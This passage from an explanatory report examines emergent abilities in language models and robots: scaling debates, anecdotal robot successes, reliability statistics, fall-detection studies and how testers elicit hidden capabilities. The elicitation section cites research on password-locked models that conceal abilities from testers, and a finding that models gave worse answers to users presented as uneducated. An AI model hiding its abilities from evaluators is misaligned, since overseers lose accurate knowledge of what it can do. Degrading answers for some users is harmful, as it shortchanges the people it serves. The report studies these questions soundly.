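Instruction-tuned models can often do a task without examples, which seems to count against this conclusion. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of Lu's co-authors, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), point out that practice on one task during instruction tuning can help with similar ones. They instruction-tuned 90 models, using LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and a set of 37 tasks, and compared them with untuned versions that received worked examples instead. The test included tasks from the tuning data, tasks related to them, and one from a category that the tuning data left out.

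The performance of the two kinds of model was significantly correlated across tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the original training data limits what both can do, and that instruction tuning doesn't remove that limit. The correlation is only moderate evidence for this, because some tasks would be easier for both kinds of model even if they solved them differently.

Berti and colleagues question whether Lu's findings still apply, citing newer models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of graduate-level science questions. But o3 had a great deal of training after its initial training on broad data, so its score can't show what the initial training alone would have achieved without examples in the prompt.

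Even if Lu and colleagues are right, the ability to use worked examples still needs explaining, because developers did not set out to train GPT-3 to do this, and larger models are better at it. Their account attributes dozens of surprising abilities to this one general skill, which should be easier to track. It also implies that a warehouse model that misses the man when asked without examples might notice him after seeing three labelled photographs.

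The model size at which a technique starts to help can also change as methods improve. Wei and colleagues report that instruction tuning at first lowered the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon got similar benefits from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

A partly correct answer is often useless to the person using a system. If the robot sends help to aisle 41 instead of aisle 14, it has the right digits in the wrong order, and help doesn't reach the man. When an ability becomes useful over a small range of model sizes, the change is sudden for the user, even if the probability of each token rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. Everyone in this dispute agrees that exact-match scores can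 jump. They disagree about whether something in the model also changes suddenly, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

Some abilities also appear suddenly under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four from the 2022 work, including naming chemical elements and translating between French and English. The translation result relies on BLEU, which scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a reference. This result is weak evidence because Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that BLEU falls steeply when the error rate per token rises a little.

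Better evidence comes from following models through training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same design and training text performed equally well at the same loss, whatever their size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and grade-school maths problems in English and Chinese, scores began to rise from near chance only when the loss fell below a certain value. The jump on the two exams remained when the team used the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

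Berti and colleagues describe a case in which training loss did not predict test scores. Elhady and colleagues further trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one on Basque text alone and the other on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. Both ended up predicting Basque text almost equally well, but the mixed version's scores on multiple-choice tests jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version's scores never rose sharply. The Basque-only version had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which agrees with Lu's account.

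This suggests that a loss threshold found in one company's models may not apply to another's. It does not directly contradict Du and colleagues, although the survey treats it that way, because they limited their claim to models trained on the same data, and here the data differed.

Gu and colleagues, also discussed in the survey, added invented biographies to a large collection of web text and found that a model learned them only when they made up more than a critical share of the training data. Below that share, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change was visible in the loss, so exact-match scoring can't explain it. The researchers argue that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the loss most, and that learning a small set of biographies would reduce the loss less than using the same capacity for other text.

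Their finding complicates the logarithmic relation between exposure and accuracy described earlier. Under that relation, every additional photograph of a collapsed person helps a little, but if there is a threshold, extra photographs might not help until they make up a large enough share of the data.

Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition in performance as models got larger on any of them. However, if the threshold comes at a different size in each model family, pooling the families would blur it. Their result is good evidence against a universal threshold set by parameter count alone, but it doesn't rule out jumps within a family.

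### Models that differ only in their random seed

Most published curves have one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, the training runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew further, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average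 accuracy mostly rose gradually.

The average score at a given size is

average = q · s + (1 − q) · f

where q is the share of runs that succeed, s is their average score and f is the average score of the failures. In an invented example, q is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes. The average climbs steadily. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success. The jump is likeliest at the third size, but it could also come at the second or the fourth.

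Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They used 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to 0%. With 10% MMLU questions, the models split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring at least 25%, the score for guessing. When the share was above 20%, all 80 models reached roughly the guessing level or better. A model three times as large reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

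The split remained under a smoother metric. At 10%, the losses on the test answers fell into separate clusters, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (p < 0.001). The losses on the ordinary training text had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

Models that score near 0% on MMLU, far below guessing, do so because they don't produce valid answers to the multiple-choice questions. The split in scores therefore mostly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format rather than how much it knew, which is close to what the measurement view would predict. Learning the format helps with every question at once, which also suggests why many questions can go from wrong to right together.

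The team's grammar experiment avoids this problem. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. They were then tested on sentences for which the rule and the shortcut gave different answers. With six layers, most of the 80 models applied the correct rule every time and scored 100%, but some consistently used the shortcut and scored 0%. Models with three layers clustered around 70% and followed neither the rule nor the shortcut consistently.

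*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and covers ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

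Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, several attention heads switched from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to particular ones. One head attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, much like the induction heads described earlier.

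To test whether these patterns caused the change, the researchers put the attention patterns of the first copy that succeeded into the last copy that failed. Changing only the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one that involves identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The earlier copy evidently lacked little besides the right attention patterns.

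An artificial task suggests why such patterns are hard to learn. The model received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more. Each output digit depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even, and the model was not told which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time the model learned which input digits determined one of the outputs. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct digits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

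These experiments are the best reason to think some jumps are real, because the probability of a single correct token rose abruptly and the researchers could make the rise happen earlier by changing the model. But they show abrupt learning during training, which isn't quite the same as a jump between model sizes. The largest Pythia model in the study is also hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, and the tasks are far simpler than judging whether a man on a floor needs help.

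### Forecasting an ability from smaller models

The dispute matters most to developers who want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. More scale was enough in that case, but the results from smaller models had given no sign that it would be.

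If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a larger model's exact-match score could be forecast by measuring something smoother, such as the probability of each correct token, extending that curve to the larger model, and converting the result into an exact-match score. The conversion magnifies small errors. Suppose the forecast is a probability of 0.95 per token, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97. For a ten-token answer, the forecast score is 60%, and the true score could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. For a 100-token answer, the forecast score is 0.6%, and the true score could be anywhere from 0.07% to 4.8%. The method also assumes that the per-token curve stays smooth, which it did not in the Pythia experiments.

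An overall score can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. As Berti and colleagues describe it, Wu and Lo sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, as model size increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends could cancel out and make progress appear to have stopped. Wu and Lo's method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to easy and hard questions and uses them to forecast the overall score beyond the jump. On MMLU, Persian questions and arithmetic, this worked better than fitting a single S-shaped curve. But the method needs existing results to sort the questions, and Wu and Lo developed it mainly on multiple-choice tests.

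A loss threshold helps predict an ability only after some model has crossed it. Once a developer knows the threshold for a task, the training loss of a new model with the same design and data should indicate whether it has the ability. Before that, all the models have losses above the threshold and score near chance, so their scores show little trend to extrapolate. Du and colleagues therefore say that nobody can predict these abilities merely by extrapolating from models with higher losses.

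Further training on a task may give an earlier sign of an emergent ability. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues, who found that models could show such an ability at a smaller scale if they were trained on the task itself. A developer could train small models on photographs of people lying in warehouses, see at what size they begin to succeed, and expect models of some larger size to succeed without that training, though how much larger would remain uncertain.

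Chance limits all of these methods. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast has to estimate both the probability that a training run succeeds and how well successful runs perform. When successes are rare, this requires training many small models. If one run in ten succeeds, a developer who trains ten models still has a 35% chance of seeing no success. Companies seldom train their largest models more than once, so even a perfect forecast might only be that the next model has a 70% chance of acquiring the ability.

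Forecasting an ability also requires choosing the task beforehand. A developer who never thought about people on warehouse floors would have no performance curve to extrapolate, and could discover the ability only by testing the finished model.

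## Whether a surprising success shows a dependable ability

When developers can't forecast an ability, they often discover it by seeing a finished system do something unexpected. One such success proves that the system can do it, but not that it would do it again. Executives and engineers have told several such stories about cars and robots, and the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

### A pedestrian behind a bus

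On the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, described a case in San Francisco in which a stopped bus partly blocked a Waymo car's lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge around the bus, and its software registered a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and steered a little wider, and then a person came out from behind the bus.

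Dolgov at first suspected that the log showed noise or a coincidence, because none of the car's sensors can see through a bus. He says that some pulses from the car's lidars, which measure distance with lasers, passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the person's moving feet. The software inferred a pedestrian from this trace and predicted where the person would go.

Waymo trains its software to detect pedestrians, so the software had been trained for this task, but it succeeded with surprisingly little information. Dolgov credits Waymo's specialised design, which adds an explicit representation of things like people and roads to what the network learns by itself. He says a general vision-language model with some further training in steering would drive well in ordinary traffic but would be "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless service needs.

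Dolgov recalls showing videos of the incident in talks, so there is a record beyond his own account. Tracing the detection to particular laser returns also makes the story more convincing, since software that often reported imaginary pedestrians would sometimes be right by luck. But he gave no figures for how often Waymo's cars miss people in the same position or report people who aren't there. Waymo's cars, of which there are about 3,000, together drive more than 4 million miles a week. If, hypothetically, 400 people a week stepped out from behind buses near these cars and the software detected 1% of them beforehand, Waymo would record four remarkable successes every week even though the ability was unreliable.

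A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows that Waymo's cars don't always get such an early warning. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who was crossing the road mid-block in a school zone. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, that the software detected the child as they began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The crash does not contradict Dolgov's story, because the two scenes may have differed in ways that matter, such as the size of the gap under the vehicle, but it does show that one log from San Francisco is weak evidence of how well the cars detect hidden pedestrians in general.

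### A question for the help desk

In 2023, Matt Klingensmith, an engineer at Boston Dynamics, and his colleagues turned the company's robot Spot into a tour guide by connecting it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. They gave the language model a list of nearby places with short descriptions, captions of the robot's camera images, and three commands it could use to make the robot go to a place, say something or ask a question. The model then wrote the next command, as if completing a computer program.

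When somebody asked who Marc Raibert was (he founded Boston Dynamics), the robot said it didn't know, suggested asking at the IT help desk, and asked the staff there. When somebody asked about its "parents", it went to a display of older robots and called them its "elders". The developers had supplied the help desk's location and the commands, and the model combined them without being told to seek help. Klingensmith attributes these responses to statistical associations, such as the one between a help desk and asking questions.

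Klingensmith published the prompt, so others can try to reproduce the behaviour, but he gives no count of how often the robot went for help. He does report that the model frequently made things up, such as repeatedly telling the team that the company's logistics robot Stretch is for yoga. This did little harm to the demonstration, because the tour only had to be entertaining and the prompt included an instruction to "make up interesting stories".

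In any more serious use, the invented facts would undermine the help-desk behaviour. Asking for help is only useful if the model can tell when it doesn't know something, and with Stretch it evidently could not. One test would be to ask the robot 100 questions the model can't answer and count how often it seeks help and how often it invents an answer.

### A slam dunk at the first attempt

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its Gemini Robotics model in March 2025 and claimed that it could solve tasks "it has never seen before in training". One published video shows two robot arms and a table-top basketball game. TechRadar's *Gemini just got physical and you should prepare for a robot revolution* describes researchers asking the robot to "slam dunk the basketball", and the robot picking up a small orange ball and pushing it through the net.

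Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, gave the first-hand account in an interview for Google's blog, *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* (Meares, 2025). Her team was giving the robot improvised requests, such as putting pens into her shoe, when they found the toy and asked for a slam dunk. Parada says the robot had never seen anything related to basketball and succeeded "on its first try".

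Her first claim can apply only to the robot's own recordings. Google built the model on Gemini 2.0, which had almost certainly learned about basketball from text and images. Picking up a small object and dropping it into a container is also a common robot exercise. The link between the phrase "slam dunk" and that movement may have been new, which would make this a modest case of combining learned skills.

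The only public evidence is Parada's account and the video, which may not cover the same attempt. Neither shows how many other requests the team tried or how many failed. Hackaday's *Gemini 2.0 + Robotics = Slam Dunk?* asked how "cherry-picked" the examples were, and Google's blog post doesn't give the figures needed to answer that.

### Retries that nobody demonstrated

The fourth case comes from a blog post that is less polished than the other sources but more candid about failure. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a master's student at the University of Toronto describes six weeks of training a vision-language-action model for a Stanford competition in household tasks. After training on 22 tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes. If it failed to grasp an object, it backed up, repositioned itself and tried again. If it hit a door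 frame, it approached from another angle. The student reports that none of the training demonstrations contained this behaviour.

The system scored 1.78% overall in the competition. The retries may still have helped, since a robot can recover from a failed grasp and then fail at a later step. But the student noticed the retries only while watching test runs and did not count how often they occurred or worked.

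The post also suggests a simpler explanation. The model had no memory of what it had just done, and the robot would sometimes carry a box to the garage and leave without putting it down. To a model without memory, the scene after a failed grasp looks much like the scene before the first attempt, so imitating the demonstrations would produce another attempt even if the model did not register that anything had gone wrong. This explains why the robot tried again better than it explains why it backed up first.

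Starting over could also cause failures. Halfway through a doorway, the robot might try to open the door again and collide with it. When the team made the model carry out 50 movements before choosing new ones, its success rate on navigation rose from roughly 30% to 100%. So what looks like skilful recovery in one situation may come from a weakness that causes accidents in another.

### How much a run of successes proves

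If a system succeeds with probability p on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. At 95% confidence, a record of n successes without a failure rules out every value of p for which that chance is below 5%. The lowest success rate still compatible with the record is therefore

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lowest compatible success rate |
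|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A system that fails 19 times out of 20 can still succeed the one time it is tried. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 99% reliable takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 attempts if one of them fails.

Even the 5% in the first row applies only if somebody decided to count the attempt before seeing the result, and people usually tell these stories because the attempt succeeded. If a robot had only a 5% chance of succeeding at each of 20 different requests, it would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one right the first time, and its developers would remember that success rather than the failures.

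The attempts also have to take place under conditions similar to those in which people will use the system. A robot that dunks the same ball into the same hoop 299 times has shown only that it is reliable with that hoop on that table. Robustness is how well success holds up when the scene, wording, sensor or model version changes, and testing for it requires varying those things on purpose.

A single success can still be informative if people had thought it impossible. Before reading the log, Dolgov would have said the car could not detect someone behind a bus. The log showed that the sensors can pick up enough information to do so, which gives Waymo a reason to test the ability systematically.

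### When almost nobody needs help

The warehouse robot needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because nobody will need help in nearly all the scenes it sees. Suppose it examines 100,000 scenes, and a person needs help in 10 of them. It detects 90% of the people who need help and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Person in need | Nobody in need |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | about 1,000 |
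| No alarm | 1 | about 98,990 |

The share of alarms that are genuine is

d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and r the share of scenes with a person in need. Here it comes to 0.9%, so staff would answer about 111 false alarms for every real one and might soon stop answering. Yet the robot judges 99% of all scenes correctly. A robot that never raised an alarm would do even better by that measure, at 99.99%.

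Improving detection does little to solve this. Finding all 10 people would add one genuine alarm, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false ones. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one scene in 11,000.

Rates that low are hard to verify. A detection rate of 90% can be shown with 29 detections in a row, by the formula for runs of successes, and a team could stage those in an afternoon. To show a false alarm rate of 0.009%, the robot would have to pass about 33,000 scenes without raising one. The scenes should also differ, because the robot may make the same mistake each time it passes the same object, such as a rolled-up tarpaulin that looks like a body. A demonstration in which someone lies down and the robot responds tests only the detection rate.

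### Telling a fallen person from a resting one

Researchers have measured both rates for falls. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) relabelled eight collections of staged falls and added 818 videos of genuine accidents and 12,000 artificial videos. Its labels separate the fall from the "fallen" state that follows, and both from lying down on purpose. Medical professionals had told the researchers that the fallen state matters because long periods on the floor are dangerous. It is also the most important state for a patrolling robot to recognise, because the robot will usually arrive after the fall.

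General models did worst at recognising people who had already fallen. Without training for the task, two vision-language models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, often labelled fallen people as lying down. On the genuine accidents, general models recognised falls about as well as purpose-trained detectors, but detectors trained on the artificial videos were substantially better at recognising people who had fallen. The artificial videos show people staying on the ground, whereas actors in staged recordings tend to get up at once.

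Schneider and colleagues conclude that making the distinction seems to require training for the task, not just a larger model. This conclusion is less secure for the best models of 2026, which are far more capable than these two. But larger models will still face this problem, because a fallen person and a resting person can look identical in a photograph. A model therefore has to rely on the surroundings or on having seen how the person got there.

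Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, tested a current commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a home fall alarm. When a simple trigger registers sound and movement, it selects a short clip from a thermal camera, and Gemini classifies the clip as showing a fall or not. Both authors are founders of the company developing the alarm.

In a public set of laboratory recordings, Gemini labelled none of the 315 clips of people lying on the floor and getting up as falls. Its only false alarms were 12 clips of people lying down on a bed, and it missed all 24 falls from the bed. The sensor has 32 × 24 pixels, so a person on the bed and a person on the floor beside it differ by only a few rows of pixels.

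Gemini's near-perfect record with people on the floor is less impressive than it seems, because it ignored them whether or not they needed help. In an occupied home, 22 clips began with someone already on the floor after a staged fall, including one who stayed there for about 20 minutes. Gemini reported none of them. It was instructed to check whether an upright person had collapsed, which these clips did not show. Junca and Junca recommend asking separately whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long.

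Gemini also mistook falls for deliberate movements. It missed 135 of the 414 laboratory falls that did not involve the bed, and in 87 of these it described the person as crouching, kneeling or sitting down. The performers usually got up within seconds, which may have made their falls look intentional. A real fall that leaves someone on the floor might be easier to recognise, but the study contains no real falls.

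### Obstacles, camera angles and darkness

Racks and pallets in a warehouse can hide part of a person's body. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, provide some evidence on how much this matters in detecting falls. They gave 2,697 short clips from nine datasets to three vision-language models and scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen clip with a fall gets a higher fall score than a randomly chosen clip without one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

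Two of the datasets, EDF and OCCU, were recorded in an apartment with the same type of camera, but in OCCU furniture partly hides the end of the falls. Before any training on falls, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.92 on EDF but only 0.61 on OCCU, while InternVL3.5 scored 0.97 and 0.95. The harmless activities in the two datasets also differ, so the furniture may not explain all of Qwen2.5-VL's drop. Still, a developer who tested only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

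The camera angle probably matters too. The three untrained models scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a dataset filmed by eight cameras around one room, but all scored above 0.99 on Le2i, another set of staged falls. The datasets differ in much more than camera angle, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the home study, Junca and Junca placed the camera low, behind a bed, so people sometimes dropped out of sight. To stop Gemini from guessing, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Gemini then missed 5 of 9 staged falls visible on camera, mostly because the body lay along the edge of the picture and Gemini classified it as out of view.

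When they removed the sentence, Gemini reported 13 of the 15 hidden falls, up from none, and all 9 visible ones. Its detection rate on falls by the two laboratory subjects set aside for testing rose from 69% to 83%. But it then also reported both occasions in the home when someone had deliberately lain down on the floor. Sound helped when the landing was hidden. With an earlier version of the prompt, Gemini reported 10 of the 15 hidden falls with the soundtrack and 5 without it.

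Thermal cameras work in the dark because they record heat instead of light, but they show much less detail. When Junca and Junca reduced the laboratory recordings from 32 × 24 pixels to 16 × 12, Gemini's detection rate fell from 69% to 48%. At 8 × 6 pixels, it was 34%. The evidence for ordinary cameras in low light is weaker. The untrained models scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on CAUCAFall, one of Ryu and Jung's datasets, but it mixes infrared recordings made in low light with recordings made in normal light.

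Success also changed with the model version. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 86% of the laboratory falls, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80%, and the newest version, 3.8, 69%. None raised a false alarm on the harmless clips. A company whose model updated automatically would have missed more falls after each update. Even with the same version, sending an identical request twice produced different verdicts on about 4% of the clips.

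### When general models do better than purpose-trained detectors

Purpose-trained detectors are hard to beat in conditions like those of their training data. Gemini detected 69% of the laboratory falls, while a small classifier that Junca and Junca had trained on other people in the same laboratory detected all of them. A hand-written rule, based on how far the top of the largest warm region drops within 1.5 seconds, detected 94%. The classifier and the rule each raised false alarms on 1.1% of the harmless clips, while Gemini raised none.

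These detectors often fail elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues trained the same type of video network on several staged datasets, then tested each trained version on new recordings from its own dataset and on genuine accidents. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real cases the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

| Training data | Falls, same dataset | Falls, real accidents | Fallen people, same dataset | Fallen people, real accidents |
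|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 | 97.7 | 33.1 |
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| UP-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 | 57.1 | 3.2 |

Training on all eight staged datasets raised the scores on real accidents to 61.2 for falls and 39.4 for fallen people. Junca and Junca, summarising the same benchmark, report that general models with 8 billion parameters scored about 68 for falls without any such training. They also note that changing one part of the prompt could move this score by up to 13 points, more than the gap between the two kinds of system.

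Ryu and Jung's comparison is fairer, because they tested every system on a dataset that had not been used to train it on falls. They trained each detector on eight datasets, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until every dataset had been the test set. They did the same with the vision-language models, and also tested those models without any training on falls.

| System | AUROC without fall training | AUROC after training on other datasets |
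|---|---|---|
| Network using joint positions | Not applicable | 0.802 |
| Classifier on CLIP features over time | Not applicable | 0.929 |
| VideoMAE, a video network | Not applicable | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.821 | 0.912 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.883 | 0.947 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.939 | 0.962 |

Without training on falls, InternVL3.5 did far better than the network that uses joint positions, slightly better than the classifier on CLIP features and slightly worse than VideoMAE. The other two general models beat only the network that uses joint positions, which was at a disadvantage because its pose estimator found a body in just 71% of the frames. Training on falls improved every general model, and InternVL3.5 then had the highest score, though its lead over VideoMAE is too small to be conclusive. The general models' original training data may also have included some of these public videos,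 which would inflate their scores.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it measures only how well a system ranks clips. To raise an alarm, the system also needs a cutoff. With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, the untrained LLaVA-OneVision averaged 69% correct across clips with and without falls, compared with 82% for the classifier on CLIP features, although their AUROC values were much closer. Choosing a better cutoff usually requires labelled examples from the place where the system will operate.

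The general model's advantage was clearest in the occupied home. Over 76 hours of ordinary life, the trigger selected 395 clips, and Gemini reported none of them as a fall. The trained classifier reported 45 and the hand-written rule 76, or 14 and 24 false alarms a day. Their false alarm rates rose from 1.1% in the laboratory to 11% and 19% in the home. That is too many false alarms for a household to tolerate, even though the classifier found 6 of the 9 visible falls and the rule found 7, while Gemini found 4.

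Several things limit this result. The classifier was trained on data from only four people in one room, so a detector with more varied training data might raise far fewer false alarms. Nine falls are also too few to measure a detection rate, since detecting 4 of 9 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Junca and Junca excluded one afternoon because they had been testing the alarm then, but they decided this after seeing that Gemini had reported a fall in it. Even zero false alarms in 395 clips is compatible with a true rate of about 0.8%, which in the warehouse example would mean roughly 760 false alarms in 100,000 scenes.

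A general model is therefore the better choice when a site differs from the available training data, nobody has labelled examples from it, and frequent false alarms would make people switch the system off. A purpose-trained detector is better when the developer has varied recordings that resemble the site, or when missing a fall is worse than checking a false alarm. A sensitive detector can also select possible falls for a general model to check. The general model will reject most of the false alarms, but also some real falls.

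The warehouse robot has features of both cases. Few fall datasets include scenes like a warehouse, which favours a general model, but the robot will usually find people who are already on the floor, and general models have done worst at detecting them. Training a general model further on varied examples of fallen and resting people might help with both problems. Ryu and Jung's results make this plausible but don't confirm it, because they counted only the fall itself as something to detect and labelled a person who stayed on the floor afterwards as harmless.

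## Whether untrained abilities can be found before deployment

Researchers could measure how well systems detect falls because they already knew to test for this ability. A developer about to release a general-purpose model also has to look for abilities that nobody has thought of. Unlike a conventional program, which has named functions and often a specification, a trained model has only its parameters and a procedure for computing with them, so its abilities show up only in how it responds to inputs. Nobody can try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

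*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if it would respond well given some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may reasonably tell it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste in a French–English dictionary. An ability is hidden from testers who don't know any prompt that brings it out.

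By these definitions, testers can prove that a model has an ability with one good prompt, but they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that it lacks one. A failed test shows only that the model did not do the task with that prompt and those tools. Even irrelevant details in a prompt can affect performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

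### Benchmarks and expert probing

Developers usually start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A program runs the model on thousands of questions and compares its scores with those of earlier models. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and developers can look more closely at any category where scores rise sharply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model the company announced in April 2026, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

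Large differences between models also may not show up on short tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview security exercises at what it calls apprentice level. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, the model solved more than 85% of them, but GPT-5.4 and two other models did about as well. The difference became clear in a long simulated attack. Benchmarks also cover only the tasks their creators thought of, so no standard benchmark would test how a warehouse robot responds to a man on the floor unless somebody had already considered that case.

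Experts can look more widely by using the model without a fixed list of questions and following up whatever surprises them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's robotics researchers did some of this with a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2. They asked several language models to steer it to a table marked with a blue X, about 25 feet behind it. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. The researchers also asked the models to take the robot once around the office corridors, and every model failed.

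Few people would have written a test question about reflections, so this kind of probing can find things a benchmark misses. But it is slow, and the team could not run enough trials on the real robot to estimate how often such failures happen. Experts also tend to try what their own field suggests. For example, a roboticist may check whether the robot avoids glass doors but not how it responds to a person lying in front of it.

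### Changing the prompt, the tools and the controls

A model that fails when asked a plain question may succeed when given worked examples, room to write out intermediate steps, or tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested unless the testers describe how they tried to bring the ability out. It cites work by METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, in which the set-up affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than the model version did.

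Berman and colleagues measured this effect in twelve language models. In one test, each model controlled a simulated robot arm directly. The model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then replied with seven numbers that specified the next movement. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. A model with no successes in 200 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

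The team then added a small red cross to the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the cross and look up which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's successes rose from 3 in 50 attempts (6%) to 16 in 50 (32%). Some of this gain came from new information, because the tool measures distance for the model. But the form of the information also mattered, since results hardly changed when the team supplied distances as a coloured map of the whole scene.

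A set-up that suits one model may not suit another. In a set of 11 navigation tasks with a simulated Go2 robot, a pretrained controller moved the legs while the language model chose the direction and speed. Replacing the robot's forward view with a view from behind and above lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points out of 100, but raised Opus 4.7's by 5.8 and Mythos Preview's by 10.7. Scores also depended on how much the models reasoned before acting. Mythos Preview scored 54.1 at its highest reasoning setting but 40.2 at a low one, slightly below Opus 4.6's best score of 40.4. A tester who chose the low setting to save money would have concluded that the newer model was no better than Opus 4.6.

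Other software can add to what a model can do. In another test, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On the 40 standard tasks, the language models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but they all did worse than MolmoAct alone because they overrode good proposals. The team then designed three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete alone. With MolmoAct's help, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them. A tester who used only the standard tasks might have concluded that the language model added nothing.

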